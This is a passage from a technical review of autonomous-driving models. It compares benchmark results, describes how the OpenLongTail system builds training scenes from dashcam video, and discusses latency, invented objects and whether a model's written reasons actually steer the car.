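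Bao and colleagues also removed the labels for objects' positions in the image but kept the rest of the explanation. Alpamayo 1.5's path rating fell from 7.81 to 7.10, while Qwen3-VL's fell from 7.54 to 7.44. For Alpamayo at least, learning where the important objects were seems to have mattered more than learning to describe them.

Results on another dataset, KITScenes LongTail, give some support to general-purpose models. Its benchmark scores planned paths against several possible manoeuvres that people have rated. Azevedo and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro scored 4.61, ahead of an entry based on Alpamayo 1.5, at 4.31. Their own small driving model scored 4.62 without the vehicle-grid task, which gives extra training in geometry, and 5.15 with it. A general model could therefore match a small specialised one on unfamiliar recordings, but not one with that extra training. Gemini 3 Pro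 is older than the best general models of late 2026, so the comparison may understate what they can do.

### Making training scenes from ordinary video

Many rare events never reach a driving dataset because only a dashcam recorded them. A typical driving model needs several synchronised cameras and an accurate record of the car's path, but a dashcam provides only one view and no such record. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reconstructs the missing views and the car's path.

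The system first estimates the camera's position, in metres, in each of 41 frames and smooths out the jitter to get the car's path. It then estimates the distance to each point in the front view and calculates where that point would appear in the side cameras. For the rear cameras, it uses earlier frames, because a parked car that was ahead a moment ago may now be behind.

Large areas remain empty, since the dashcam never recorded them. A video-generating model fills them in, one camera at a time, and uses the views it has already generated to keep neighbouring views consistent. It also receives six numbers for each part of each image:

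(d, o × d)

where d is the direction of the line of sight, o is the camera's position and × is the vector cross product. Together these numbers identify a line in space, whichever camera is looking along it, which helps the model draw the same kerb in the right place in two views.

Liu and colleagues checked this by finding matching points in pairs of generated views. On streets absent from training, 82% of the matches fitted the cameras' geometry, compared with 19% for the best of four earlier methods. The views' pixel values were much less accurate. For the left-hand view, the reported score corresponds to a typical error per pixel of about 22% of the full brightness range. Some of this error is unavoidable because the model has to fill in what stood beside the car.

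To test whether the scenes improve driving, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Alpamayo R1 and ran it in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator that rebuilds recorded streets in 3D and draws new camera images as the car moves. Alpamayo R1 takes four views. The left and right views were synthetic, and the other two came from the original front camera, one of them a cropped close-up. The table gives the average score across rare events, the collision rate, and the score in work zones. Higher scores are better.

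| Extra training data | Average score | Collision rate | Work-zone score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% | 0.683 |
| 10,000 randomly chosen drives | 0.716 | 11.1% | 0.936 |
| The same, plus rare events with real side views | 0.764 | 0% | 0.938 |
| The same, plus rare events with synthetic side views | 0.748 | 0% | 0.935 |
| The same, plus synthetic side views for Waymo's rare events | 0.748 | 5.6% | 0.950 |

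Synthetic side views were nearly as useful as real ones, which is the strongest result for the method. The main reported improvement, from 0.534 to 0.748, is less impressive because 85% of the gain (0.182 of 0.214) came from random drives. In work zones, the random drives produced the entire gain, and adding the first set of synthetic scenes made no difference. The random drives may have adapted the model to the cameras and streets used in the test, or the work zones may have required little beyond ordinary careful driving.

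The collision rates also seem to rest on few cases. Liu and colleagues describe 53 events with two runs each, but 11.1% and 5.6% match two collisions and one collision in 18 cases. If the rates do come from 18 cases, the synthetic scenes prevented two collisions.

### Whether synthetic scenes widen coverage

OpenLongTail makes more recordings usable, but someone must still have filmed the event, such as a flagger directing traffic, and chosen the clip. Liu and colleagues ran into this limit when they added Waymo's recordings to Nvidia's and the score at complex junctions fell from 0.747 to 0.699. They then counted 671 Nvidia examples of cones, closures or temporary signs overriding the normal lanes, but only 52 from Waymo. Nvidia's set had 62 examples of a person directing traffic, and Waymo's had none.

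Converting those Waymo recordings could not give a driving model practice with a flagger. Footage from the dashcams in millions of ordinary cars could fill such gaps. Liu and colleagues produced plausible extra views from consumer dashcam clips, but they did not report training a driving model on them, so the benefit of dashcam footage, the largest potential source of training scenes, is still untested.

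Selection can leave out scenes in less obvious ways. For nuReasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted clips into predefined types and rated their difficulty, and people checked the results. A clip qualified only if something unusual had made the driver brake, yield, change lanes or otherwise alter course. This rule removes many dull clips, but it would also remove a clip of a driver correctly ignoring spilt paint, which a model prone to swerving at it needs as a training example.

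More examples of a familiar category can still help. Work zones make up a large share of nuReasoning, and limiting them to 20% of the training data lowered the best model's planning score from 73.1 to 68.1. The limit also reduced the total amount of data, so Huang and colleagues could not tell whether the score fell because the data was less varied or because there was less of it. Either way, the result supports continuing to collect many kinds of work zones after the first few hundred examples.

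A generator that created whole events from a written request could produce events no one had filmed. Someone would still have to think of the request, and there would be no human driver's path to show the right response. Developers would need a rule-based expert or a simulator to supply that path. Such experts also make mistakes. Bulat and colleagues' expert, for example, hit a vending machine it had room to pass.

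Synthetic images can also train a driving model to make mistakes. Suppose a dashcam records a driver moving left around a trench, and the generator draws a van in the left-hand view where the lane was empty. The training path now leads into the van. Checking that the views match would not catch this error if the generator drew the same van in all of them. The driving results from Liu and colleagues suggest that such errors were too rare to cancel the benefit of the synthetic images, but Liu and colleagues did not count the errors.

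### Delay, invented objects and reasons the car ignores

Models that write out their reasoning may respond too slowly for driving. After training on AnchorReasoning, the eight models took 4.5 to 7 seconds per frame, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 62 to 97 metres. The version of Huang and colleagues' model that wrote its reasoning took 1.7 seconds, during which the same car travels 24 metres. Dong and colleagues point out that slow answers do no harm in the CARLA simulator, so a model can score well there despite a delay that would be dangerous on a road.

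BLUE's gate reduced SimLingo's average delay from 1.40 to 0.55 seconds by skipping the language step on most frames. The remaining frames still take about as long as before. If the gate keeps the language step mainly for difficult scenes, the car will respond most slowly in those scenes, where it has the least time to react.

Models also describe things that aren't there, as SimLingo did on Fail2Drive when it reported a car or a cyclist instead of people walking. One remedy is to make the model point to each object it mentions. After training on AnchorReasoning, Alpamayo 1.5's points fell on the right object in 92% of matched cases, and Alpamayo R1's in 40%. Software could compare such points with lidar data and discard objects where the lidar detected nothing solid. This wouldn't catch an object that the model failed to mention, or a traffic light whose colour it got wrong.

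The written reasons may also have little effect on what the car does. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues measured how often their model's stated reasons matched its planned speed on Bench2Drive. They matched 93.2% of the time, and still matched 87.2% of the time in a version whose planner never received the reasons. The planner and the part that writes the reasons had learned from the same expert, so they tended to agree without influencing each other. For steering, the two versions' match rates were almost identical, at 85.2% and 85.0%.

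An explanation that matches the car's action is therefore weak evidence that the stated reasoning caused the action. An engineer investigating why a car drove between two cones could wrongly trust a plausible explanation from a part of the system that had no influence on the path.

### Slow reasoning beside a fast planner

The usual way to deal with the delay problem is to let a fast planner drive while a slower model provides occasional guidance. Dong and colleagues used this approach in a hallway, and Waymo's system uses it on a much larger scale. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also make the language model removable. During training, a small substitute network learns to reproduce the language model's hidden reasoning from the driving features alone, so the planner can then work with either the language model or the substitute.

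On a processor designed for vehicles, their system took 35 milliseconds per step without the language model and 172 milliseconds with it. SimLingo took 418 milliseconds on the same hardware. A car moving at 50 km/h travels about 0.5, 2.4 and 5.8 metres in those times.

The language model had little effect on driving. On Bench2Drive, the system's driving score was 95.97 out of 100 without the language model, 96.06 with it running on every frame, and 97.03 with it running on every second frame. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues chose the every-second-frame setting on the same benchmark, so they treat the gain as only indicative. In AlpaSim, the score was 89.5 with or without the language model.

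Most of the gain on Bench2Drive came from situations where the car had to negotiate with other traffic. The score rose from 84.5 to 96.9 on 15 routes with left turns across oncoming cars. This is encouraging for the example street, where the car also has to wait for a gap. But the tests mostly used standard scenes, and a substitute network that has learned to imitate reasoning about familiar traffic may do it badly in other conditions.

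Dividing the work also leaves the fast planner to handle the hardest situations, those that change suddenly. A slow model could recognise the closure from 100 metres away, conclude that the cones lead left and instruct the planner in time to follow them. If a van then appears in the oncoming lane, that instruction is out of date, and the planner has to stop the car without waiting for a new instruction.
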